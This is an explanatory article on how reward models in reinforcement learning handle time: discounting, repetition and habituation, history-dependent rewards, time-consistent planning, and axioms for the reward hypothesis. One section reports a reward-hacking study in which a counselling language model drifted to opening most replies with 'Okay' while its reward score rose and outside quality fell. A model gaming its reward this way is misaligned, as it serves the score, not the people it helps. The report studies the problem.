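# Reward models that account for timing, discounting and repetition

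## What does an ordinary reward model assume about time?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The program (the *agent*) observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that grades the action. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the idea with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are switching the heater on and off. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. After many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, because that brings more reward.

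Training pushes the agent towards a high total, so an action that pays nothing now can still be worth taking. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this total, the *return*, for a course of events lasting H steps as

r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … + γᴴ⁻¹·r(H−1)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes, while if γ = 0.95, it loses 5% of its remaining weight with each step of delay.

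Somebody has to supply the rewards. In a video game the score will do, but nobody has a formula for a properly cleaned table or a considerate reply. Developers therefore often use a *reward model*, a function that scores the agent's behaviour and that they usually fit to human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games, and marked the better clip in each pair. A neural network then learned to give every moment a number, r̂, so that the sums of these numbers predicted the choices:

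P(judge prefers clip 1) = exp(sum of r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(sum of r̂ over clip 1) + exp(sum of r̂ over clip 2)]

This is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the two sums, so two clips with equal sums each get a probability of one half, whatever the order or spacing of the events in them.

The method needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions for Atari games and simulated walking, and about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues point out that their formula has no discounting, which could mean that the judge is "indifferent about when things happen" within a clip, and they call explicit discounting a reasonable alternative. Most later work kept the plain sum anyway, according to *SP3O* (2026), which presents a way of learning from such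 comparisons without a reward model. It adds that people may prefer one of two clips with equal sums because of where it leaves the agent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found no rigorous treatment of discounting in this line of research. It offers only the speculative advice to infer the reward with the same discount that the human judge applied, which requires knowing that discount.

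With language models, delay mostly doesn't matter because each episode has only one step. The agent's action is a whole answer to a prompt. That answer does not determine the next prompt, and implementations usually set γ = 1. The standard reward model, as Lambert describes it, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one that people chose and one they rejected.

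### What a single score leaves out

A reward model's score depends only on its input, so anything missing from the input cannot affect the score. If the input is a two-second clip, the score cannot reflect anything that happened before the clip began. When a reward model scores a language model's answer, the prompt may include earlier turns of the conversation, so the model could in principle give a lower score to a joke the user has already heard there. But the prompt does not show how many other answers opened with the same phrase, or how many hours passed between two messages, unless someone adds that information.

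In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. During training, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The researchers write that this opening is harmless in a single reply but not in most replies. The reward model's score kept rising, while the result on an outside counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. "Okay" alone can hardly explain the decline, since the team found 20 such patterns in counselling. Because the replies came from different conversations, the example is good evidence that the score doesn't account for how common a phrase has become, but weaker evidence about how quickly any one patient would tire of it. Training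 on several turns with a simulated user, with the scores of the separate replies averaged, did not prevent the problem.

Earlier examples still affect the training data, through the people who label it. Lambert notes that people's preferences change as they label many examples in a row, while the usual method treats each label as independent of the last. If a labeler gets bored and rates the fortieth similar answer lower, the method treats the lower rating as evidence of a fault in that answer, or as random error.

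### Four slices of pizza

Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, want to set limits on how often an AI agent repeats a behaviour, and they use pizza to show why timing matters. Someone who eats a whole pizza at once gets less out of each further slice. Someone who eats a slice every two hours gets hungry again in between, so the value of the next slice drops and then climbs back. (Their plot of this uses gaps of 20 minutes, and its curves are hypothetical.)

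Suppose the first slice is worth 10 to a hungry eater, and each further slice in the same sitting is worth 3 less than the one before. Four slices at 8:00 are then worth 10 + 7 + 4 + 1 = 22. If a four-hour gap restores the full value, slices at 8:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00 are worth 10 each, or 40 in total, so the eater does much better by spreading them out.

A reward model whose only input is the slice gives each of these identical slices the same score r, so both schedules add up to 4r. No value of r gives 22 for one schedule and 40 for the other. More data does not help, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a preference of one half whenever the sums are equal. That prediction would stay the same even if the judge picked the spaced schedule in every one of a thousand comparisons.

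An economist would probably use diminishing returns here. McGraw Hill's *Diminishing marginal utility*, a textbook supplement, writes utility as U = f(X), where X is the amount consumed, and assumes that each additional unit adds less than the last. This works for the eater at 8:00, with f(1) = 10, f(2) = 17, f(3) = 21 and f(4) = 22. But X doesn't include when each unit is consumed, so f also gives 22 for the four slices spread over the day, which is 18 too low.

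Henry and colleagues, whose example uses paperclips instead of pizza, state that the usual curve assumes all the units are made and delivered at one moment, t = 0. They also cite Hartmann's work on the demand for golf, in which a round is worth less to someone who has played recently and regains its value after a while. The problem therefore also arises outside food and other bodily needs.

### Delay, repetition and standpoint

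"Taking time into account" can mean at least three things for a reward model, and a method that handles one of them may not help with the others.

Accounting for time can mean giving an outcome less weight the longer it is delayed, as the discount factor does. In the pizza case, this turns a tie into a preference for the worse schedule. If every slice scores 10 and the discount is 5% an hour, eating all four slices at 8:00 still earns 40 points, while spacing them out earns only about 30. With the eater's real values and the same discount, the spaced schedule still scores higher, by about 30 to 22.

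Accounting for time can also mean that earlier repetitions should change what an outcome is worth. The fourth slice at breakfast is worth 1 because of the three before it, and would be worth 1 even to an eater who did not discount. Psychologists call a decline through repetition *habituation*, a decline because the need has been met *satiation*, and the return of the value after a break *recovery*. The standard economic model of choice over time includes a discount rate but none of these effects, so a person's choice in the model between Italian and Thai food tonight does not depend on what they ate last night.

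Finally, it can be a question about when someone makes the judgement. The evening before, a hungry eater might gladly order a fifth slice for 8:10. At 8:10, after four others, it is worth −2. By the next morning the discomfort has passed, and the eater may remember the whole breakfast as a treat. All three judgements concern the same slice with the same history before it, and it is not obvious which of them a reward should follow. Judges who compare clips or answers give their opinion just after watching or reading, often on behalf of someone else who will live with the result later. That is one standpoint among several, and we can't tell whether it is the right one from a discount factor or a good model of satiation.

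### Adding the past to the state

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action, and *history-dependent* if it also depends on earlier events. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that most research on learning from human feedback assumes rewards are Markov.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, put the difference in symbols. Let G be a person's evaluation of a whole course of events, and let s and a be the state and action at each step t. The ordinary assumption is

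G = sum over t of R(s(t), a(t))

and they replace it with

G = sum over t of R(s(t), a(t), h(t+1)), where h(t+1) = δ(h(t), s(t), a(t))

Here h is a hidden state that builds up over time, and δ is the rule that updates it. h can represent either a fact about the environment that the person can see but the recorded state omits, or something in the person, whose response to each new event depends on what they have already seen. One of the paper's test tasks is an example of the first. An agent moves around a plane and earns reward from a treasure only if it has already collected a key. The state contains only the agent's position, so it doesn't show whether the agent has the key. Adding one yes-or-no entry to the state would record this.

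That repair is called *state augmentation*. Adding a summary of the past to the state turns a history-dependent reward into a Markov one. For the pizza, the simplest summary is a counter c for the hours since the last slice, where 4 means "four or more". Waiting an hour raises c by 1, and eating a slice resets it to 0. Each slice scores 4 + 1.5c, using the value of c just before the eater takes it, so a slice after four or more hours scores 10 and a slice straight after another scores 4. The four slices at 8:00 total 10 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 22 and the spaced slices total 40. Both totals match the eater's.

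Ordinary algorithms can work with this reward, since c and the action determine it. The agent must also observe c, or it could get a reward of 4 one time and 10 another in what looks like the same situation. Knowing the time of day would not be enough, because an empty stomach and ten slices in the past hour are both possible at 20:00.

The counter is still a poor model of appetite, as a single long sitting makes plain:

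| Slice | Worth to the eater | Score from the counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | −2 | 4 |

The totals match at four slices only because of the particular constants used. After five slices, the eater's total is 20 and the counter's is 26. An agent that maximised this reward with unlimited pizza would keep serving slices for 4 points each, because the counter records when the last slice came but not how many came before it.

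A different single number would do better. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) shows that one memory variable is enough to produce both habituation and recovery, if it rises with each input and fades when the input stops, and if the response weakens as the variable rises. For pizza, this variable would be a tally of recent slices that falls over the hours. The tally would be high after four slices in a row, when the next slice could score below zero, and low again by the afternoon.

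Researchers in neighbouring fields do the same with other summaries of the past. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds a habit stock, a running measure of past consumption, to the state as a "taste state". *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) deals with repeated choices from a fixed set of actions. It gives each action its own state, which changes every round depending on whether the agent has just chosen that action. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses a reward machine, a finite set of situations with rules for moving between them and for assigning rewards. The pizza counter's five values could be the situations in a very small reward machine.

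All of these constructions require someone to choose a summary of the past and a rule for updating it. The bandit model, for instance, assumes that the update rule for each action's state is known. Early and colleagues note that the relevant summary is typically not known beforehand for the rewards people have in mind.

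## How does discounting work, and when does it make plans inconsistent?

Delay is easier to include in a reward than repetition, because the agent doesn't have to remember anything and only needs a weight for each length of delay. The standard return multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γᵗ, which is called *exponential* or *geometric discounting*. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 at one step away, about 3.5 at ten steps and about 0.05 at fifty. If γ = 0.99, the same reward still counts as about 6 at fifty steps.

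A common summary of γ is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ). It is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and therefore the value of receiving 1 at every step forever. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. In both cases, steps beyond the horizon still carry more than a third of the total weight, so the horizon is not a cut-off. Its length in real time depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, it is under two minutes if a step lasts a second and over three months if a step lasts a day, so a developer who shortens the steps without changing γ makes the agent more short-sighted.

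### Reasons to discount

One reason to discount future rewards is that people do. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) cites experiments in which people were willing to pay to receive a reward earlier.

Another reason to discount is that the process may end before the reward arrives. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that discounting by γ suits an agent that has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step and cares about nothing afterwards. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore behaves as though it faced a 1% risk of death at every step, and its effective horizon is the number of steps it can expect to live.

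The other reasons for discounting are technical. Without discounting, an agent that runs forever collects an infinite total reward whether it earns 1 or 2 per step, so comparing totals doesn't show which is better. Also, as γ approaches 1, distant rewards add variance to the agent's estimates, and learning becomes slow and unstable, according to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026).

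These reasons can justify different values of γ. If a developer chooses 0.99 because training goes well, that is no evidence that the agent's users care 1% less about an outcome for each step they wait. Lattimore and Hutter also discuss an argument that separate discount weights are unnecessary, since the environment itself can give smaller rewards later or carry a risk of ending. They find this elegant, but point out that explicit weights let the designer directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

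### A preference that changes as the date approaches

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites a large body of evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount along a different curve, called *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward after a delay of t has the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a steeper early drop.

Their illustration is a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today. If the stranger offers $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would choose the larger sum. A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.2 per day gives both answers (values in millions, judged today):

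| Dates on offer | Value of 1 on the earlier day | Value of 1.1 on the later day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 or day 1 | 1 | 1.1/1.2 = 0.917 |
| Day 365 or day 366 | 1/74 = 0.01351 | 1.1/74.2 = 0.01482 |

The first day of waiting reduces the value by 17%, and the 366th reduces it by about 0.3%. An exponential discounter compares 1 with 1.1γ in both rows, so it makes the same choice each time.

Now suppose the person always measures the delay from the current day. At first they plan to wait for the larger payment on day 366. On day 360, with the smaller payment five days off, the discounted values of the two payments are equal (1/2 against 1.1/2.2). From day 361 the person prefers the smaller, earlier payment, although they have learned nothing new. This violates *time consistency*, the property that a plan judged best now is still judged best later if no new information arrives.

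Choosing differently between the stranger's two offers doesn't prove that anyone would abandon a plan in this way, because the person judges both offers on the same day. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) reports experiments that could distinguish this pattern from an actual change of plan. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made *stationary* choices, which stay the same when both dates shift by the same amount. About half of the subjects with inconsistent choices had stationary preferences. So some people keep to their plans despite showing the stranger's pattern, while others change their plans without showing it. A hyperbolic curve measured in a single sitting is therefore weak evidence about what someone will do when the planned date arrives.

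### Which weights keep an agent consistent?

Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which discounting schemes are time consistent. They let the agent use a different list of weights at each time. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

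Plans stay consistent only if each later list of weights is a rescaled copy of the first. Rescaling is enough because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. An example shows why it is also necessary. An agent weights day 10 twice as heavily as day 11 on Monday, but three times as heavily on Tuesday, and it can choose a reward of 1 on day 10 or 2.5 on day 11. On Monday, the earlier reward is worth as much to it as 2 on day 11, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday, the earlier reward is worth as much as 3 on day 11, so it no longer does. A choice like this exists whenever the ratio between two dates' weights changes.

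If the weights depend only on delay, then only exponential discounting is consistent, a claim that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. Let w(k) be the weight for a delay of k days. Today, the next three days have weights w(1), w(2) and w(3). Tomorrow, the same days will have weights w(0), w(1) and w(2). Consistency requires one list to be a rescaled copy of the other, so w(1)/w(0), w(2)/w(1) and w(3)/w(2) must all be equal. If this common ratio is γ and w(0) = 1, the weights are 1, γ, γ², γ³.

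This argument does not apply to weights attached to calendar dates. If the agent gives each date a weight at the start and never changes it, the lists are identical and the condition holds for any curve. For example, an agent is consistent if it cares equally about everything up to a fixed date and about nothing after it. An agent with weights t^(−β), where t is its age and β > 1, is also consistent. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* that this agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages.

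Even the hyperbola with k = 0.2 is consistent if its t counts from a fixed day 0. On day 0, a person who discounts this way chooses 1 immediately over 1.1 a day later. They also plan to wait for 1.1 on day 366 rather than take 1 on day 365, and when day 365 comes they still prefer to wait. However, they no longer treat the same offer alike on different dates, since on day 365 they turn down the deal they accepted on day 0. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doesn't consider this much of a loss, because he sees some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. An artificial agent that discounts this way has a practical drawback too, since its state must include a clock to determine which weights apply.

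Exponential discounting can also make plans inconsistent if γ changes over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent choosing between a reward of 100 at step 3 and one of 110 at step 4. At step 0, the agent uses γ = 0.95 and prefers the 110 (a discounted value of 89.6, against 85.7 for the 100). At step 1, its γ drops to 0.75 and it prefers the 100 (56.3 against 46.4).

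Small departures from the condition cause limited losses. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on how much an agent loses, by its own initial standard, when its weights change over time. The loss is small if the differences between successive lists of weights add up to little, so rounding errors in γ are not a concern.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

If an agent's preferences will change, its behaviour depends on whether it foresees the change and whether it can do anything about it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the three weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which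 is better than the 0 for going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is the immediate next step, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, which is worse than going home.

An exponential discounter that buys the membership is always willing to exercise, because it buys only if γ is above about 0.59 and is willing to exercise whenever γ is above about 0.53.

A *naive* agent assumes it will carry out its plan. It buys the membership and then goes home, for a total of −1, the worst of the three possible outcomes by its own initial standard. Lattimore and Hutter describe a worse case, in which an agent looks only at the current step and the next. It can stop at any time and collect a prize that grows with each step it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The next prize is always bigger, so the agent never stops and earns nothing. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9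 would stop at the third step.

Lamont and colleagues produced similar procrastination in a simulation. Their agents could take a reward of 4 at any step or work for six steps towards a reward of 1,000. One hyperbolic agent planned, at each of 200 steps, to take the 4 now and start on the long route next. It never started, and earned 792 where a patient agent earned 33,000. The exponential agents never departed from their plans, although the more short-sighted ones also earned only 792. (The paper's account of which values of k make an agent patient conflicts with its own formula, so the pattern of behaviour is more trustworthy than the settings that produced it.)

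A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. It knows it would not exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership and ends with 0. Researchers model this as a game in which each time step has its own player, and they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions, but there may be more than one. The growing-prize example has two. Each player does better to wait if the next player will stop, and to stop if the next player will wait, so the players alternate between stopping and waiting. The agent gets 1/2 if the first player stops and 2/3 if the first player waits, and the theory doesn't determine which happens.

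Sophisticated policies are also hard to compute. With a constant γ, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When γ varies over time, Gan and colleagues show that even deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so the time grows exponentially in the worst case. Learning such a policy by trial and error is at an early stage, and *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress in continuous time as very limited.

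A *committed* agent chooses the plan that looks best at the start and gives up the chance to revise it. It buys the membership, exercises, and gets the full value of 1. People may have to pay to commit themselves, for instance through a contract with a penalty, whereas a program can store a plan with an action for each step. In terms of Lattimore and Hutter's condition, commitment replaces weights that restart at every step with weights tied to fixed dates. This makes the agent consistent by letting its initial judgement override all later ones. Giving the initial judgement priority is a choice about whose evaluation counts, not a mathematical result.

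### Hyperbolic discounting as an average

A hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential ones. Take the weights γ^(kt) for every γ between 0 and 1 and average them equally:

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = [γ^(kt+1)/(kt + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(1 + kt)

Averaging two exponential discount curves, with equal weight on γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, shows why the averaged curve flattens out. After one day the average is 0.745, a drop of about 25%. By day 10 the γ = 0.5 curve is close to zero, so the average falls by only about 1% per day. The same flattening occurs when a group averages the exponential discounting of members with different rates.

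This average can be interpreted in terms of risk. Let λ be the *hazard rate*, the rate at which promised rewards fall through. If λ is known and constant, the chance that a reward survives to time t is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender, who should charge interest according to the borrower's risk of default. A lender who doesn't know the risk should average over the possibilities. If λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is exactly 1/(1 + kt), a result that Fedus and colleagues take from Peter Sozou's 1998 work.

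This result does not justify changing one's plans, though people sometimes use it to defend hyperbolic discounting as rational. Schultheis and colleagues note that the expected hazard falls as time passes without a loss. For k = 0.2 per day, it is 0.2 at first, 0.1 after five days and 0.0027 after a year. If the stranger's promise has held for a year, there is good reason to trust it for one more day. An agent that updates its beliefs as the promise holds gives a reward at time τ, seen from time t, the weight S(τ)/S(t), where S is the original survival curve. Dividing by S(t) only rescales the original weights, so the agent is consistent. A discounter becomes inconsistent by restarting the survival curve each day, ignoring how long the promise has already held.

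Fedus and colleagues used the average to build a learning agent. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate *Q-values*, the expected return from taking a given action in a given state, by setting the current value equal to the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This works only if γ is the same at every step. Hyperbolic discounting has no single γ, so the team had one neural network learn Q-values for many values of γ at once, each in the ordinary way, and approximated the integral with a weighted sum of those Q-values.

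In the first test, Pathworld, the agent makes a single choice among paths. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end. The agent trained without hazards, then faced an unobserved hazard rate that varied between episodes. When the hyperbolic agent's k matched the true hazard distribution, the mean squared error of its value estimates was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential agent. The advantage depended on that match. The error was 0.493 when k was twice the right value and 0.814 when it was half. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235 and the best exponential agent's, with γ = 0.975, was 0.266. An exponential agent with that γ had also chosen the best path in the original test, so its errors there were in estimating the paths' values, not in choosing among them.

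The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, in 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then trained a control agent that learned the same set of Q-values but chose its actions with a single exponential γ, and it did nearly as well. The benefit apparently came from predicting rewards over several horizons at once, which helps the network learn useful features, rather than from acting on hyperbolic preferences.

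### General discounting combined with attitudes to risk

Fedus and colleagues' agent chooses its action from the current state alone, ignoring how much time has passed. In effect, it restarts the hyperbolic discount curve at every step, like the naive gym-goer. This doesn't show up in Pathworld, because the agent there makes only one decision. Schultheis and colleagues had already objected that such a fixed policy cannot represent preferences that change over time. Moghimi and colleagues go further and call the approach "theoretically incoherent", because the resulting policy may not be the best one for any single objective.

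Their own method handles any discount curve that never rises, together with a range of attitudes to risk. The agent's state includes the time step and a *stock*, a running total of the discounted rewards so far. The agent learns the whole probability distribution of future returns, where an ordinary agent learns only the average. If d(t) is the weight of step t, C(t) the stock and G(t) the return still to come, both on the scale of step t, then

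C(0) + G(0) = d(t) · [C(t) + G(t)]

The left side is the total outcome as judged at the start. The agent can calculate the right side at any moment, so it can keep pursuing its original objective throughout the episode. For problems with a known end, it works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each combination of state, time and stock. This is the committed agent described earlier. Moghimi and colleagues use "time-consistent" to mean that the weights stay fixed to the start of the episode.

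A small grid world shows how discounting and risk interact. The agent can head for one of six targets, numbered 1 to 6 from nearest to farthest, with different average payoffs and different amounts of luck involved. The best target was different in all six combinations:

| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Target 2 | Target 1 |
| Mildly averse | Target 3 | Target 5 |
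| Strongly averse | Target 4 | Target 6 |

Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose a farther one. The hyperbolic curve is steeper than the exponential for short delays and shallower for long ones, so it penalises a short wait more but adds little penalty for waiting longer for a safe payoff.

In a second test, an agent invested money towards two goals, one halfway through and one at the end that was worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, the risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.99 bought the early goal in 27.5% of runs, and the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 did so in 43.8%. This shows that the hyperbolic agent was more impatient, but it doesn't show that the shape of its discount curve mattered. Moghimi and colleagues read the difference as a preference reversal that exponential discounting cannot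 capture. However, with only two rewards, a risk-neutral agent's choices depend on the ratio of the later reward's discount weight to the earlier one's, which is 0.70 for this hyperbola and 0.86 for γ = 0.99. An exponential agent with γ of about 0.976 would also have a ratio of 0.70 and should behave the same way as the hyperbolic agent.

The Atari agent learns many Q-values, as Fedus and colleagues proposed, but their weights change during the episode. The Q-value for each γ is weighted in proportion to its initial weight times γᵗ, so the larger values of γ gradually dominate. This is the same calculation as updating a belief about the hazard, where each step survived makes lower hazards more likely. The agent scored higher than a version with fixed weights in 39 of 50 games, with a median improvement of 18%. Part of that gain came from knowing the time, because against a fixed-weight version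 that also knew the time, the agent scored higher in 33 games, with a median improvement of 8%.

It also beat an ordinary exponential agent with γ = 0.99 in 40 games, by a median of 51%, but that agent had neither the clock nor the training in predicting over several horizons. There were three runs per game, each of 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. Because the weights shift towards larger values of γ, the new agent gives later rewards more weight as an episode goes on. Scores were undiscounted totals, which favour agents that value later rewards, so some of the remaining 8% may come from a longer horizon and not from sticking to a plan.

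## Which preferences over whole histories can a reward express?

Exponential discounting is the only consistent choice if a reward's weight depends only on its delay. This leaves open whether a discounted reward can represent what people want. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that it can in his *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal.

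Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a person's preferences for this to hold. They start from preferences over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories, because actions have uncertain results. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
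|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Being unable to rank justice against mercy, even as equals |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Apple over banana, banana over chocolate, chocolate over apple |
| Independence | If an apple beats a banana, a coin flip for an apple or chocolate beats the same flip for a banana or chocolate | A limit on average risk |
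| Continuity | If an apple beats a banana and a banana beats chocolate, some weighted coin between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana | Putting safety above any amount of profit |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event changes the strength of all later preferences by the same factor | Wanting whatever one hasn't just had |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that each history h has a utility u(h), and that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility. That is already enough to define a reward. If an event t follows the history h, its reward is the utility it adds:

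r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

For the pizza eater, this correctly gives 10, 7, 4, 1 and −2 for five slices in a row. A reward that can depend on the whole history can therefore express any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

### The axiom that habituation breaks

A Markov reward, which the agent can compute from its latest observation and action, also needs the fifth axiom. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone goes to a concert or stays at home, and they must queue for an hour before one of the two outcomes. If γ = 1 for queuing, the axiom requires them not to care which outcome the queue delays, however much they prefer the concert.

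Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ, both depending only on the current event, give

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and γ = 1 gives a plain sum. An event with γ(t) = 0 works like the end of an episode.

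If γ(t) can be any positive number, the fifth axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to a simpler condition called *memorylessness*, under which someone who prefers A to B must also prefer "t, then A" to "t, then B". Habituation breaks this condition. Suppose a salad is worth 8 to the pizza eater, whether or not they have just had pizza. They prefer a first slice (10) to the salad, but after that slice they prefer the salad, since a second slice is worth only 7. Two slices have a utility of 17, and a slice followed by a salad has 18. Fitting the formula to both utilities requires 10 + 10γ = 17 and 10 + 8γ = 18, so γ for eating a slice would have to be both 0.7 and 1.

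The conflict disappears if the observation includes how much the eater has had, because r can then be 10 for a first slice and 7 for a second. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same fix for some attitudes to risk. In their example, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best choice is the opposite of the number it received, so the agent has to remember that number.

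A preference for variety causes the same problem even when no single dish loses its appeal. Suppose a cook can serve pasta or rice at lunch and again at dinner, and the only requirement is that the two meals differ. The reward for rice at dinner must be higher than the reward for pasta if lunch was pasta, and lower if lunch was rice, so the reward at dinner has to depend on what was served at lunch.

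This is a household version of a counterexample that David Abel and colleagues published in 2021. They also proved a general theorem, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For any finite environment, policies can be divided into good and bad in such a way that no Markov reward gives every good policy a higher value than every bad one. Adding memory to the state creates a new environment, and the theorem applies to that one too. This is less worrying than it sounds, because some of these divisions are strange. One separates two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, which Bowling and colleagues treat as equally good because they produce identical histories.

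More memory can fix some broken axioms, but not independence. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest earnings it can get with an average safety margin of at least 0. Fast driving earns 10 with a margin of −1, and slow driving earns 5 with a margin of 0, so the company prefers slow driving. Now suppose that under either choice the taxi has a 50% chance of staying parked, which earns 0 with a margin of +1. Fast driving then gives average earnings of 5 and a margin of 0, while slow driving gives 2.5 and 0.5. The company now prefers fast driving, and this reversal violates independence. No utility function over histories fits these preferences, so no summary of the past can repair the reward.

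A company that put safety above any amount of earnings would break continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that such preferences can require a reward made of several numbers, compared in order of priority. The best policies for these rewards share many convenient properties with those for ordinary rewards, unlike the best policies under constraints like the taxi company's.

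### A discount that depends on the action

Most reinforcement learning uses one fixed γ, although the theorem allows it to vary from event to event. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example in which every fixed γ gets some preferences backwards. A walker follows a cliff forever along a high, middle or low path. They can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

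| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Start on the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, jump down after one step | 70 |
| Start on the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, jump down twice after one step | 60 |

Suppose γ = 0.9. One step along the middle path turns a prospect worth 80 into one worth 70, so its reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Repeated forever, this gives a discounted total of −20. A step along the high path has a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, for a total of −30. The model therefore ranks the middle path above the high one, even though the middle path has a utility of 0 and the high path has a utility of 50. Changing γ doesn't fix this, because the reward for the middle step always exceeds the reward for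 the high step by 10(1 − γ).

Pitis solves this by letting the discount Γ(s, a) depend on the state s and the action a. A step on the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, which halves the weight of everything after it. Staying there forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and taking one step there before the two jumps is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required. The middle path gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and the low path gets a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.9.

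He derives this form from seven axioms. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Another makes the agent indifferent between policies that generate the same process, and another makes the distant future matter less and less in the long run. The remaining one, *dynamic consistency*, is time consistency from one step to the next. The utilities before and after an action must therefore rank lotteries over the same plans identically, so they can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The multiplier is Γ(s, a), and the constant is the reward R(s, a):

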